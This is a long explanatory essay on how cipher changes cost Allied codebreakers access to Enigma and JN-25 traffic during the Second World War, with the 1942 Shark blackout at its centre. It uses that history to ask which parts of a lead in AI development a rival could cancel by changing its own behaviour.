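# Can a rival cancel a secret intellectual advantage? Codebreaking blackouts and leads in AI

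## What is a secret intellectual advantage, and how can it be lost?

A secret intellectual advantage is knowledge or skill that one side has and its rival does not know about or cannot yet match. The classic example is the ability to read an enemy's enciphered messages. During the Second World War, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, read much of the German radio traffic enciphered with the Enigma machine, while the German command continued to trust the machine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*, a power that reads another's messages without the senders' knowledge has "an intelligence source of unparalleled accuracy and utility". But it can lose that source overnight. On 1 February 1942, the German navy introduced a new cipher, Triton, for its Atlantic U-boats, and Britain could not read their messages again for more than ten months.

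Companies and governments now also compete over the knowledge and skill needed to build advanced AI. Some of it is already secret, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, predicts that other countries will hide any breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage. Whether a leader in AI could lose its advantage, as the codebreakers lost the ability to read U-boat traffic, depends on what the advantage consists of and how a rival might take it away.

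### How a rival takes an advantage away

A rival can copy an advantage by studying what its owner publishes or sells, make the same discovery independently, or steal the secret through a spy, a captured document or a break-in. It can also change whatever the advantage acts on, so that the owner's knowledge no longer applies.

Copying, rediscovery and theft all leave the owner's own ability intact. A chemist whose formula a competitor has stolen can still make the product, but has lost the lead over that competitor. A countermeasure is a change in the target that stops the ability itself from working, whether or not the rival knows it will have that effect. The rival need not understand the ability or possess anything like it. The German navy could stop Britain from breaking Enigma without knowing how to break it, or even knowing that Britain was reading its messages. Navies replace keys and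 codebooks on a schedule, and a routine replacement can set codebreakers back as much as one meant to shut them out.

An advantage is perishable if a rival can end it by changing its own behaviour, without matching the skill behind it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, make the same distinction between ordinary and clandestine weapons. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but the reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch, by cyber and electronic means, rely on flaws that North Korea could repair once it understood them. Green and Long want policymakers to ask how easily the adversary can counter a capability and whether the owner has a replacement. Perishability is therefore a matter of degree, since a countermeasure that requires a new codebook is a much more immediate threat than one that requires a new fleet.

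In a cumulative advantage, by contrast, each gain makes the next one easier, and the advantage survives a rival's changes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most ambitious version, the belief that past a certain point a leader in AI could maintain its lead indefinitely or even widen it. An advantage can build on itself for years and still depend on something the other side can change, as codebreaking did.

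### Ciphers, keys and the Enigma machine

A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or figures from a book. A cipher works on the letters one by one, whatever they mean. The German navy used both together. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* explains that its operators shortened weather reports and convoy sightings with codebooks, then enciphered the resulting groups on Enigma. Every cipher has a general system, which may stay the same for years, and a key. The key consists of settings that the sender and receiver must share, and they change it at set times.

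Enigma looked like an old typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When the operator pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard, where short cables swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, each containing 26 wires in a different arrangement. A reflector at the far end sent the current back through the rotors by another path, through the plugboard again, and on to a lamp, which showed the cipher letter. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every key press and occasionally turned its neighbour, so the cipher letter for O could change from one press to the next. The reflector made the machine reversible, so a receiver with the same settings could type the cipher text and see the plain text light up. It also meant that no letter could be enciphered as itself.

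Printed tables gave every operator on a network the day's key: which rotors to use, in what order, how to set the movable ring on each, and which letters to connect on the plugboard. Choosing three rotors from a box of five allowed 60 orders (5 × 4 × 3), and the navy's box of eight allowed 336. Each order had 17,576 rotor positions (26 × 26 × 26). Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of possible settings, including the plugboard, above a thousand million million. Capturing a machine was therefore of little use without the key.

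The tables did not specify where the rotors should stand at the start of a message. The operator chose that himself and told the receiver by means of an indicator. Copeland describes the procedure that the German army and air force followed from the autumn of 1938 to May 1940. The operator picked two groups of three letters, say VAK and RBG. He sent VAK openly, turned his rotors to VAK and typed RBG twice, which might give the indicator PRUKAC. Then he turned the rotors to RBG and typed the message. The receiver, whose machine had the same daily key, set his rotors to VAK, typed PRUKAC, read RBGRBG and knew where to begin. The repetition guarded against poor reception, but it also helped codebreakers, because they knew that the first and fourth letters of the indicator stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

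### A toy cipher and a weather word

A much simpler cipher shows how different changes affect a codebreaker. Suppose a weather station opens every report with the word WEATHER and encrypts its reports with simple substitution, in which each letter has one fixed stand-in. The key is the list of stand-ins, and it changes at midnight.

On Monday the report begins with VTQZITK. The codebreaker writes WEATHER underneath and sees that it fits, because the second and sixth letters match, as the two Es require. So V must stand for W, T for E, Q for A, Z for T, I for H and K for R. That morning headquarters sends an order in the same key, KTZKTQZ QZ ZIKTT, and those six letters are enough to read it as RETREAT AT THREE.

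At midnight the key changes, and all six of Monday's letter identifications become worthless. Tuesday's report opens DVZGSVI, so the codebreaker writes WEATHER underneath again and a minute later has six new ones. An order that reads DZRG GSVIV comes out as WA?T THERE, and anyone can fill the gap. The codebreaker has lost Monday's letters and a minute's work, but the method still works.

On Wednesday the station starts from Tuesday's list but moves every stand-in one place along the alphabet after each letter, so WEATHER becomes DWBJWAO. The two Es now appear as W and A, while W stands for E in one place and H in another. The codebreaker may still guess the opening word correctly, but knowing what a letter stands for in one place no longer shows what it stands for elsewhere. Someone may still work out the sliding rule, but that would be a new method, and nobody can say beforehand how long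 it will take to find.

On Thursday the station goes back to Tuesday's weak cipher but replaces the word WEATHER with a group from a codebook. Now the codebreaker has no word to write under the cipher letters. With enough text, counting letters would still break this simple cipher, because the letter standing for E appears most often. That would not work against Enigma, whose cipher letters tended to appear equally often, as Wilcox (2024) notes in *Solving the Enigma*, a history for the US National Security Agency.

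### Cribs and bombes

Codebreakers call a stretch of guessed or known plain text a crib. Those working against Enigma found cribs in habits much like the toy station's. Copeland describes German weather stations that regularly began messages with "wetter fuer die nacht" (weather for the night), and Wilcox describes a shore station that opened its daily report with the weather in the Bay of Biscay. To find where the phrase lay, a codebreaker slid it along the cipher text and ruled out every position where a letter would have had to stand for itself.

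A crib in the right place did not yet give the key. For that Bletchley Park used the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, and which tested rotor settings at high speed. The plugboard was the great obstacle, since it swapped letters before they reached the rotors and nobody outside the network knew how. Turing got round it by looking for loops. Suppose that the crib pairs E with A at the second letter of a message and again at the fifth. Call the letter that the plugboard swaps with E *x*, and write S₂ and S₅ for what the rotors do to a letter at those two points. Then S₂ must turn *x* into whatever letter is plugged to A, and S₅ must turn that letter back into *x*:

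S₅(S₂(*x*)) = *x*

This holds at the correct rotor setting, however the Germans arranged the cables. The bombe joined replicas of the Enigma rotors end to end to imitate several such loops, ran them through all 17,576 positions, and stopped wherever the letter fed in came back out of every loop. A wrong position passes one loop by chance about once in 26 times, so three loops leave about one false stop per full run for each guess at *x*, few enough for a clerk to check by hand.

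In July 1939, Dillwyn Knox, a senior British codebreaker, warned that the Germans might cancel the indicator system at any moment. Polish codebreakers had built a machine to attack the indicators before the war, but Turing designed the bombe so that it could work from the text of the messages. German stations would keep reporting the weather even if their indicator procedure changed. Using the text made the attack more robust, but it could still fail, as Thursday in the toy station example shows.

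### Access and skill

Access is being able to read a given target now. Skill is the people, methods and machines that can win access. Each can exist without the other, though from outside both look like "breaking Enigma". Erskine records that by August 1940 Bletchley Park had all eight naval rotors and still could not break naval Enigma. Its first bombe was already running, but the naval section had almost no cribs, and without them, in his words, "the bombes were useless". Wilcox recounts the reverse in the summer of 1941, when captured lists of daily keys let Bletchley read naval messages without using the bombes at all, until the lists ran out. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office in the First World War, also owed its start to acquired material, according to *The Sting*, another American official history.

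Reading messages also helped codebreakers keep reading them. Copeland points out that they had to be reading the traffic already to find cribs. They searched old decrypts for stock phrases and used them to break the next day's messages. While this continued, the advantage behaved like a cumulative one. But it did not meet the other half of the definition, because a countermeasure that stopped the reading also stopped the supply of cribs needed to start again. The codebreakers kept their skills and machines, but how useful these were against the changed target varied a good deal from case to case.

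### What a lead in AI consists of

A lead in AI has more parts than a codebreaking success, and the parts are very different from one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names three things the United States would have to secure to stay ahead: compute (the computing power that trains and runs models), model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and algorithmic secrets. (It calls racing for such a lead highly dangerous.) Researchers' methods for making discoveries and experience in using models also belong on the list, though they are less tangible.

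Specific discoveries, such as a training technique or a better way of preparing data, are the closest to secrets in the ordinary sense. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that these may not spread beyond a company because the data are proprietary, the algorithm is secret, or the improvement only suits the company's own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. Research methods, such as knowing which experiments are worth running and what a failed training run probably means, are harder to write down and exist largely as researchers' own knowledge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and skill, so researchers who change jobs can take much of this with them.

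A trained model, on the other hand, is a file of weights. The weights can be copied in minutes, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that present security cannot stop a determined state from stealing them. But a working service needs more than the file. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a company keeps even when it publishes its weights, including the tools that the model can use and the "harness", the software that prompts the model repeatedly, reads its outputs and handles its failures. Running all this well takes experience. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* considers this operational knowledge and customers' trust the most durable part of a lead, more durable than the model's quality.

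One can put rough numbers on some of these parts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and asked what accounted for their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has the form

transformed score = constant + β × log(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

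The period effect measures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", measures whatever lets one company get higher scores than another from the same compute. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Proprietary techniques mattered far more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

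On these figures, the largest part of a lead at the frontier came from computing power, which was neither secret nor strictly intellectual, since rivals can know that a company has more chips than they do. But the estimate gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so a technique that a company found halfway through and used in a single model is counted in the unexplained remainder. That remainder is large. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. The data also stop in March 2025, so they don't cover the models and research methods of late 2026.

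Bletchley Park lost the ability to read U-boat messages because the German navy changed its own encryption. In AI, the side trying to catch up (the follower) also controls its own software, secrets, purchases and publications. The leader's advantages may include discoveries, research methods, trained models, compute and experience. Which of these could the follower cancel by changing its own behaviour, and which would it have to match?

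## How did the change of 1 February 1942 blind British codebreakers?

By the end of 1941, Bletchley Park was regularly reading the messages between the Atlantic U-boats and their headquarters, though it could only just do so. Hut 8, the section that attacked naval Enigma, worked mainly on the cipher that the British called Dolphin, which U-boats in the Atlantic shared with surface ships in home waters. By August 1941, when the captured lists of keys ran out, Hut 8 could find the keys itself. About 20 U-boats were in the North Atlantic that summer, according to Erskine, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer convoys around them. Copeland records that those U-boats sighted no convoys in the first 23 days of June.

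### Weather reports and scarce bombes

Many of Hut 8's cribs came from weather reports. U-boats sent German forecasters short coded reports of conditions in the Atlantic. The operator used a codebook, the *Wetterkurzschlüssel* (weather short signal book), to turn each observation, such as the direction and type of swell, into a letter, then typed the letters into Enigma. A weather station on shore rebroadcast the data to German ships in a hand cipher. Hut 10, Bletchley's weather section, had been reading that hand cipher since February 1941, and in May the Royal Navy took a copy of the codebook from a German weather ship, the *München*.

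Hut 8 could now work backwards from the rebroadcast, which showed what weather the U-boat had reported, and use the codebook to recover the letters the operator had typed. Those letters were a crib for the intercepted Enigma signal. They were in code rather than German, but the bombe needed only the letters that had gone into the machine.

German dockyards were another source of cribs. When minesweepers had cleared a channel, the Germans often announced it both in naval Enigma and in a dockyard hand cipher that Bletchley could read, so codebreakers could use the hand-cipher version as a crib for the Enigma one. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines purely to provoke such announcements.

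After finding a crib, Hut 8 had to test it against the possible rotor orders. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, calculates that one bombe could make about 50 runs a day, so it would have needed almost seven days to try all 336 orders. Bletchley had five bombes in June 1941, and Hut 8 could generally use only one.

Turing had found a way to shorten the list of 336 possible rotor orders. If two messages pass through Enigma at the same rotor positions, the same plain letter becomes the same cipher letter in both. So when a clerk lines the two texts up correctly, matching letters appear more often than they would by chance. Hut 8 took messages from the same day whose starting positions agreed in their first two letters, slid one text along the other through every offset from −25 to +25, and scored the matches. The scores showed which rotor stood in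 the right-hand slot and often which stood in the middle. This method, called Banburismus because its special sheets came from a printer in Banbury, cut the list to between three and 60 orders. The Germans also kept each rotor order for two days. On the second day a bombe needed to try only one order, and with a crib it could find the new settings in under 20 minutes.

Banburismus worked best with 400 messages a day and became much harder with 300. It also required the current bigram tables, the printed lists of letter pairs that operators used to disguise their indicators. When the navy changed those tables in late November 1941, Banburismus stopped. Bletchley then had 16 bombes, four of them out of order, and in early December it had to use all the working ones on the Dolphin key for a single day, 30 November. Banburismus resumed only in January, after a raid on the Norwegian coast brought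 back the new tables, so Hut 8 had barely recovered when the next changes came.

### The changes of early 1942

On 20 January 1942 the navy introduced a second edition of the weather codebook. Hut 10 could still read the rebroadcasts and learn what weather a U-boat had reported, but Hut 8 could no longer tell which letters the operator had typed. Like the codebreaker on Thursday in the toy example, Hut 8 knew what the message meant but had nothing to write under the cipher letters.

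Twelve days later, on 1 February, the U-boats in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean switched to Triton, which the British called Shark. It had its own daily keys. While U-boats and surface ships shared Dolphin, one solved key had opened the messages of both. Now Hut 8 could no longer learn the U-boats' rotor order or plugboard for the day by solving Dolphin. It could still read Dolphin through 1942, because the surface ships kept the old three-rotor machine and the dockyard cipher still provided cribs, but the same people failed against Shark with the same methods and bombes.

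Shark also came with a new machine, the M4, which had a fourth rotor called Beta. To fit Beta into the same case, the designers replaced the old reflector with two thinner parts, Beta and a new reflector. Beta fitted only in the leftmost position, so the other three rotors could still stand in only 336 orders. Four rotors chosen freely from a set of nine would have allowed 3,024 (9 × 8 × 7 × 6). The operator could set Beta to any of 26 positions before he began a message, but it did not turn while he typed. For the length of a message, the M4 therefore behaved like a three-rotor Enigma with one of 26 different reflectors.

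According to the reference site Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the Germans developed the M4 because Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, became suspicious as their results fell. He insisted on a more secure machine, even though German intelligence assured him that Enigma was unbreakable. Germany never concluded during the war that Enigma had been broken.

### Why knowing the new rotor did not help

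Hut 8 had worked out the wiring of Beta and the thin reflector by the end of December 1941, a month before they came into use on Shark. Some German stations already had M4 machines and were supposed to leave Beta in a neutral position, but on 17 December someone forgot. Sale, in *The Doldrums Again*, quotes two signals from that afternoon. At 14.47 the U-boat command's radio station reported that a message had been "wrongly enciphered" and repeated its contents, a report from U-131 that four destroyers had hunted it. A signal at 16.30 gave B as the setting at which the faulty message could be read. Together, the signals revealed the text of the message and the position of Beta.

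The design also helped the Allies. Most of the navy still had three-rotor machines, and U-boats had to be able to communicate with them, so the designers wired Beta and the thin reflector to work together exactly like the old reflector when in the neutral position. *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a secret US Navy history, credits this feature with allowing the Allies to recover the new wiring before anyone had captured a copy.

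But the wiring was of little use without the day's key, and Hut 8 needed a crib to find the key. The weather reports would have provided one before the codebook changed. With the new codebook, Hut 8 had a complete description of the M4 but no crib to use on a bombe.

Banburismus could not fill the gap, because the fourth rotor made comparable messages too rare. Three hundred messages make 44,850 pairs. If operators spread their starting positions evenly, about 66 of those pairs would agree in the first two letters (44,850 ÷ 26²). On the M4 the position of Beta must also agree, which leaves two or three pairs (44,850 ÷ 26³). Erskine estimates that Banburismus on the M4 needed about 7,800 messages a day, or 300 for each of Beta's 26 positions, and no M4 cipher ever carried close to that many.

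### Seventeen hours or eighteen days

Suppose that Hut 8 had somehow found cribs for ordinary Shark messages. Bletchley had only three-rotor bombes, and such a machine could imitate just one position of Beta at a time. To cover all 26, it had to repeat the whole search 26 times. Erskine gives the time for a run over 60 rotor orders as about 17 hours if Beta's position was known:

17 hours × 26 = 442 hours, or about 18 days

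The same rate gives the cost of shorter and longer searches on one bombe.

| Rotor orders tested | Beta's position known | All 26 positions of Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 7 hours 22 minutes |
| 60 | 17 hours | 442 hours (18 days) |
| 336 | 95 hours (4 days) | 2,475 hours (103 days) |

Even without Banburismus, Hut 8 did not always have to test all 336 rotor orders, because the Germans chose them by rules. Sale lists several in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*. For instance, the same rotor never stood in the same slot in two successive two-day periods, and none stood on the left three times in a month. By keeping track of past orders, Hut 8 could sometimes reduce the list to ten or 20. But it could do this only if it had solved the preceding days, and during the blackout it had not. Testing one crib against every order and every position of Beta would have taken more than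 eight days, even if all 12 bombes that were working in December 1941 had done nothing else.

How much the fourth rotor contributed to the blackout depends on the relative importance of the lack of bombes and the lack of cribs. In *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals*, Sale mainly blames the shortage of bombes, because Bletchley had no four-rotor bombes and too few three-rotor ones to search the extra positions. Erskine gives more weight to the missing codebook. The way the blackout ended supports Erskine, since Hut 8 got back into Shark with three-rotor bombes after obtaining a copy of the codebook.

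### The codebook from U-559

In 1942 the British apparently considered a special operation to seize Shark material but decided against it, because the Germans might have noticed and changed Dolphin as well. The material came instead from an ordinary U-boat hunt. On 30 October 1942 a group of British warships, including the destroyer HMS *Petard*, forced U-559 to the surface off Port Said in Egypt after a long attack. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and a 16-year-old canteen assistant, Tommy Brown, recovered its codebooks. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine suddenly sank while they were trying to get equipment out.

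Erskine thinks they were almost certainly after the boat's M4. The Admiralty had told the fleet to make every effort to capture an Enigma, even though Hut 8 had known the wiring since the previous December and did not need one. Hut 8 needed the second edition of the weather codebook, which was already off the boat. Nobody has explained why the documents did not reach Hut 8 until 24 November.

With the book, Hut 8 could make weather cribs again. Sale gives a worked example. The U-boat's weather codes come to 11 letters, which Enigma turns into 11 others:

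| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code letters (the crib) | Z | Y | R | Q | S | O | V | K | V | Q | M |
| Cipher letters | K | Q | J | M | U | A | U | J | S | Z | L |

S pairs with U at position 5, U with V at position 7, and V with S at position 9. These pairs form a closed loop, the pattern the bombe was built to test. Most of the other letters link into a chain (L with M, M with Q, Q with Z, and so on). An improved bombe could also use this chain, because the plugboard always swapped letters in both directions.

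This is a good crib by the standards of weather signals, and Sale had to try more than 50 starting positions before he found one that produced it. It still makes the bombe stop about ten times for each rotor order, or some 600 times in a run over 60 orders, and someone has to check the stops by hand. With real signals, direction-finding stations also had to locate the U-boat, Hut 10 had to have broken the weather broadcast for that patch of sea, and the German operator had to have encoded his observations correctly, which operators often failed to do.

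Hut 8 still had to work out Beta's position. If the weather reports used all 26 positions, each run over 60 rotor orders would take 18 days. After hundreds of bombe runs, Hut 8 found that Beta was always in the neutral position for these reports. Shore stations with three-rotor machines had to be able to read them, so the U-boats sent them with the M4 imitating the older model. A three-rotor bombe could therefore test the 60 orders in 17 hours.

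Solving a weather report gave Hut 8 most of that day's Shark key, because other Shark messages used the same rotor order, ring settings and plugboard, even if they set Beta to a different position. When Hut 8 then had to deal with Beta, it could recover the day's basic rotor setting fairly easily by trying every possibility.

On 13 December 1942 Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen Atlantic U-boats, ending a blackout of 315 days. *Break of Naval Enigma*, an online account, dates the positions to between 5 and 7 December, so they were about a week old. Hugh Alexander, who was running Hut 8 at the time, wrote in his internal history that the blackout ended on 7 November. Erskine considers this a mistake and suggests that Alexander was thinking of the earliest messages that Hut 8 later read from its backlog.

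In December the U-boats still had the M4 and their own keys, so the captured codebook had been enough to let Hut 8 back in. When a third edition replaced it in March 1943, Hut 8 lost Shark again, but only for nine days. The codebook would have been far less useful if the German navy had not kept Beta in neutral for its weather reports for the sake of compatibility. Turning Beta away from neutral would have required no new equipment on the U-boats, but every station that read the reports would have needed an M4. Erskine doubts that Hut 8 could have broken Shark before four-rotor bombes came into service in June 1943, if at all, without the captured codebook and this German practice.

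### The sinkings of 1942

While the British could not read Shark, U-boats sank so many merchant ships that they threatened to decide the war. According to *Brief Review of War in the Atlantic*, a US Navy history, monthly losses had fallen to about 60,000 tons in December 1941, on the eve of American entry into the war, the lowest figure since May 1940. They rose to about 535,000 tons in March 1942 and 626,158 in June, and November was the U-boats' most successful month of the war up to then.

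The attack on shipping off the American coast began in January, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, before the Atlantic U-boats' cipher changed in February, so the blackout does not explain why it began. Germany had declared war on the United States in December, and its U-boats moved west to a coast where merchant ships were sailing without convoys. In 1941, decrypts had protected ships mainly by helping the Admiralty route convoys around waiting U-boats. They could do much less for ships sailing alone along a coast, where the enemy could guess their routes.

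Later events support this. American countermeasures curbed the sinkings in April, and as coastal convoys spread, the U-boats moved to the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, where defences were weaker. By the summer, the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Pound, reported that convoys on the American east coast had "produced the anticipated decrease in losses" and were having the same effect in the Caribbean, according to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of the British official naval history. Losses in these waters fell because ships had begun to sail in convoy, even though Bletchley could not read Shark at any point in those months.

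The number of U-boats was rising as well. Only 60 to 65 boats accounted for the June total, roughly 10,000 tons each, which reflects how poorly defended their targets were more than the size of the fleet. By November an average of 90 were operating in the Atlantic. Germany was also reading some British naval signals, as documented in *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* (1943), a report by GCCS, Bletchley's parent organisation.

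The blackout probably did most harm from the late summer of 1942, when stronger coastal defences sent the U-boats back to attacking convoys in groups in the middle of the ocean, beyond the reach of land-based aircraft. Rerouting had worked best there in 1941. Even there, codebreaking can't be credited with the whole difference between the two years. The US Navy history attributes the improvement of summer 1941 partly to new bases in Iceland for escorts and aircraft, and there were far more U-boats to avoid by late 1942. In the following winter, when Hut 8 was reading Shark again, the German navy could keep 180 U-boats in the Atlantic, with 120 operating at a time and the rest on their way out or home.

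## Which cipher changes did codebreakers overcome, and what carried over?

The Allies lost access to other Enigma traffic both before and after Shark. Between 1938 and 1945, codebreakers repeatedly had to find a new way into traffic they had been reading the week before, which took them anywhere from a day to more than a year. One interpretation is that each change closed one way in, but the codebreakers kept what they had learned and used it to find the next. This fits some of the cases much better than others.

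### Poland, 1938

Polish codebreakers began reading German army Enigma in the early 1930s, after the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors. Until September 1938, every operator on a network turned his rotors to the same starting position, printed in the day's key, and typed his three-letter message key twice. From a day's enciphered message keys, Rejewski could list which fourth letter always went with each first letter. If A went with N, N with P, P with L and so on, the chain eventually came back to A, perhaps after nine steps. The plugboard affected which letters were in a chain but not how long it was, so Rejewski could look up the chain lengths in a card catalogue of all 105,456 rotor settings (six orders × 17,576 positions). The catalogue took more than a year to compile, but after that, finding a day's key took about 15 minutes.

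In November 1937 a new reflector made the catalogue useless. The Poles compiled another in somewhat less than a year, and Rejewski credited their greater experience for the speed. The next change came just after they finished it, or possibly before.

On 15 September 1938 the German army and air force told each operator to choose his own starting position for every message and send it unencrypted. This ended the chains, because the indicators no longer came from a common position. But operators still typed the message key twice. In about one message in eight, a letter of the key came out as the same cipher letter both times, like the S in SZVSIK. Only about 40 percent of rotor positions can produce a given repeat, so each such message ruled out more than half the possibilities. Rejewski's colleague Henryk Zygalski recorded the remaining positions as holes in large paper sheets. He stacked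 the sheets for about ten messages, and light shone through wherever a position fitted all of them. Ten sheets leave one or two candidates in each rotor order (0.4¹⁰ × 17,576 ≈ 1.8).

Rejewski also designed a motor-driven machine, the bomba, which needed only three repeats. The Poles built six, one for each rotor order, and could find a key in about two hours. They recovered from the new procedure in less than three months.

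On 15 December the Germans issued two more rotors. Operators now chose three rotors from five instead of from three, which raised the number of possible orders from six to 60. Rejewski had worked out the new rotors' wiring by about the New Year. He could use his earlier method on messages from the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, because it used the new rotors but kept the old indicator procedure until July 1939. But finding the army's keys now took ten times as much equipment. The Poles had completed only two sets of sheets and would have needed 58 more, along with 54 more bombas. Without these, they could read only the few messages that did not involve the new rotors. In January the Germans also began connecting more letters on the plugboard. This further hampered the bomba, which worked only when the plugboard left the repeated letter unchanged.

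Rejewski later described this as a change of quantity rather than of kind, yet it caused a longer blackout than the one on Shark. In July 1939, with war approaching, the Poles gave their methods to Britain and France, and Bletchley Park began punching sheets for all 60 orders, a total of 1,560 sheets (60 × 26) with about 1,000 holes in each. In January 1940 Turing took a set to the Polish team, which had escaped to France. On 17 January, thirteen months after the new rotors appeared, the Poles used it to solve the key for 28 October 1939. They had known what to do almost from the start but lacked the people and machines to do it.

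### Britain, May 1940

The sheets worked only because operators typed the message key twice. The German army and air force stopped doing this in May 1940, around the start of the attack on France, which made the sheets, with their about one and a half million holes, useless. Knox had warned of this ten months earlier.

Hut 6, Bletchley's section for army and air force Enigma, turned to the operators' habits. John Herivel had suggested that after setting the rings for the day, an operator might turn the rotors only a place or two before sending his first message. If many operators did this, the starting positions they sent unencrypted would cluster around the day's ring settings. Hut 6 looked for such clusters without success at first, but found them after the May change, and Herivel's tip became one of its main methods of breaking Enigma.

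Operators also chose easily guessed message keys, such as names, obscenities or neighbouring keyboard letters. Hut 6 called these cillies. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history, gives a late example from a German police network. On 6 April 1944, two messages had the unencrypted starting positions WIR, UCH, IGA and TEN. Someone filled the gaps to make "Wir brauchen Zigaretten" (we need cigarettes), which gave the secret message keys BRA, ENZ and RET. Each correct guess supplied three letters of plain text at a known starting position, and Hut 6 used these to solve the day's key.

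By exploiting these two kinds of mistake, Hut 6 was soon breaking Red, the air force's main key, regularly and by hand, according to *The History of Hut 6*. The blackout lasted only a few weeks. Turing's bombe, which did not depend on indicators, arrived that summer. The sheets were no longer useful, but Hut 6 still knew the machine's wiring and had learned a lot about the people who used it.

### The Pacific, May 1942

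Enigma's wiring stayed much the same from one key to the next, so codebreakers needed to learn it only once. The Japanese navy's main code, which the Americans called JN-25, gave them less to keep. NSA's *JN-25* (2021) describes a codebook of about 27,500 entries, each with a five-digit group, and a second book containing 30,000 random five-digit numbers, called additives. The operator looked up a word's code group and added the next number from the second book, without carrying tens. For example:

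38214 (code group) + 65370 (additive) = 93584 (group sent)

The system was weak because operators used the same additives many times. Suppose another message uses 65370 to disguise the code group 51027, so the operator sends 16397. Subtracting one sent group from the other, without borrowing, gives 87297, which is also the difference between the two code groups because the shared additive cancels. By lining up many such overlaps with the help of IBM sorting machines, codebreakers could recover the additives and remove them. They could then begin guessing what the code groups meant from stock messages, such as requests to enter port.

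Everything the codebreakers had learned was about numbers that the Japanese navy had chosen arbitrarily and could change. The navy introduced a new codebook in December 1940 and replaced the additive book three times in 1941. After each change, according to NSA, American codebreakers had to start again "virtually at the beginning". By August 1941 they had recovered only about 2,000 code groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases. The British team in Singapore had recovered about as many from other parts of the book, so exchanging results doubled each side's collection, but they still could not read the messages.

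According to United States Cryptologic History's *A Priceless Advantage*, the Americans finally broke into JN-25 on 13 March 1942. In May the decrypts showed that Japan was preparing to attack Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific, and that its carriers would approach from the northwest. On 25 May the codebreakers in Hawaii solved the separate cipher the Japanese used for dates and worked out that the attack would come on 4 June. Two days later the Japanese navy introduced a new cipher for JN-25, which made almost every message sent from then on unreadable.

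Even before the change, the Americans were reading only a fraction of the traffic. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, reported on 26 May that his stations picked up 60 percent of the possible messages and decoded 40 percent of those, or about a quarter of the total. After the change, the Americans could still work through older messages. On 31 May they found one showing that fighter pilots from the carrier *Zuikaku* had moved to another force, so the ship could not take part. They found less and less as the supply of older messages ran down. They also studied who was sending messages to whom, and used direction-finding to locate the transmitters. These methods identified all five destroyer squadrons attached to the Japanese striking forces, but the carriers kept radio silence and the Americans did not know where they were.

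The Americans were lucky that the change came late. *Naval Base Melbourne*, an online history that cites the naval historians Willmott and Lundstrom, reports that the Japanese navy had scheduled it for 1 April, then postponed it to 1 May and again to 27 May, for unknown reasons. A change on 1 May would have hidden most of the messages that revealed the Midway plan. Captain Laurance Safford, a senior American naval codebreaker, instead credits the people in Singapore, the Philippines, Hawaii and Washington who did the "drudgery" of recovering additives and code groups long before America entered the war. Both explanations can be right. The Americans could not have read the messages in May without that work, but a change on schedule would have made much of it useless before Midway.

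The blackout continued after the battle, but by the spring of 1943 the Americans were reading JN-25 again. Their methods and sorting machines carried over to later editions of the code, but they had to rebuild their lists of additives and code groups.

### Shark, March 1943

Hut 8 relied on the weather codebook from U-559 to get back into Shark in December 1942. On 10 March 1943 the German navy introduced a third edition of the codebook. Bletchley feared losing Shark for several months, according to Erskine, but Hut 8 was reading it again after nine days.

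Hut 8 found its new cribs in another book from the same submarine, the *Kurzsignalheft* (short signal book), which U-boats used to report a convoy. They sent these reports, like their weather reports, with the fourth rotor, Beta, in its neutral position, so three-rotor bombes could handle them. The Admiralty knew where its own convoys were, so if direction-finding showed which convoy a U-boat had met, Hut 8 could write the report itself and look up the code letters.

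In Sale's reconstructed example, a U-boat sights a convoy in grid square BD1491, heading 70 degrees at 10 knots. The short signal book turns this report into 20 letters. Two more letters, which Hut 8 would not know, identify the boat.

| | |
|---|---|
| Code letters (the crib) | CKSA KAFV MWZJ QKDX QRZA ?? |
| Cipher letters | QGMI VVEE SERQ YGBW IAHK HW |

Hut 8 could also combine several reports. A third captured book listed the starting position for each indicator, so the codebreakers knew the rotor positions in one report relative to those in another, even without the day's key. In Sale's example, one report pairs D with U, another pairs U with A and A with V, and another pairs V with K. Together they form the chain D–U–A–V–K, which needs only a few more links to be enough for the bombe. Once Hut 8 had the day's key, it could also decipher the new weather reports and begin to work out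 the entries in the third edition.

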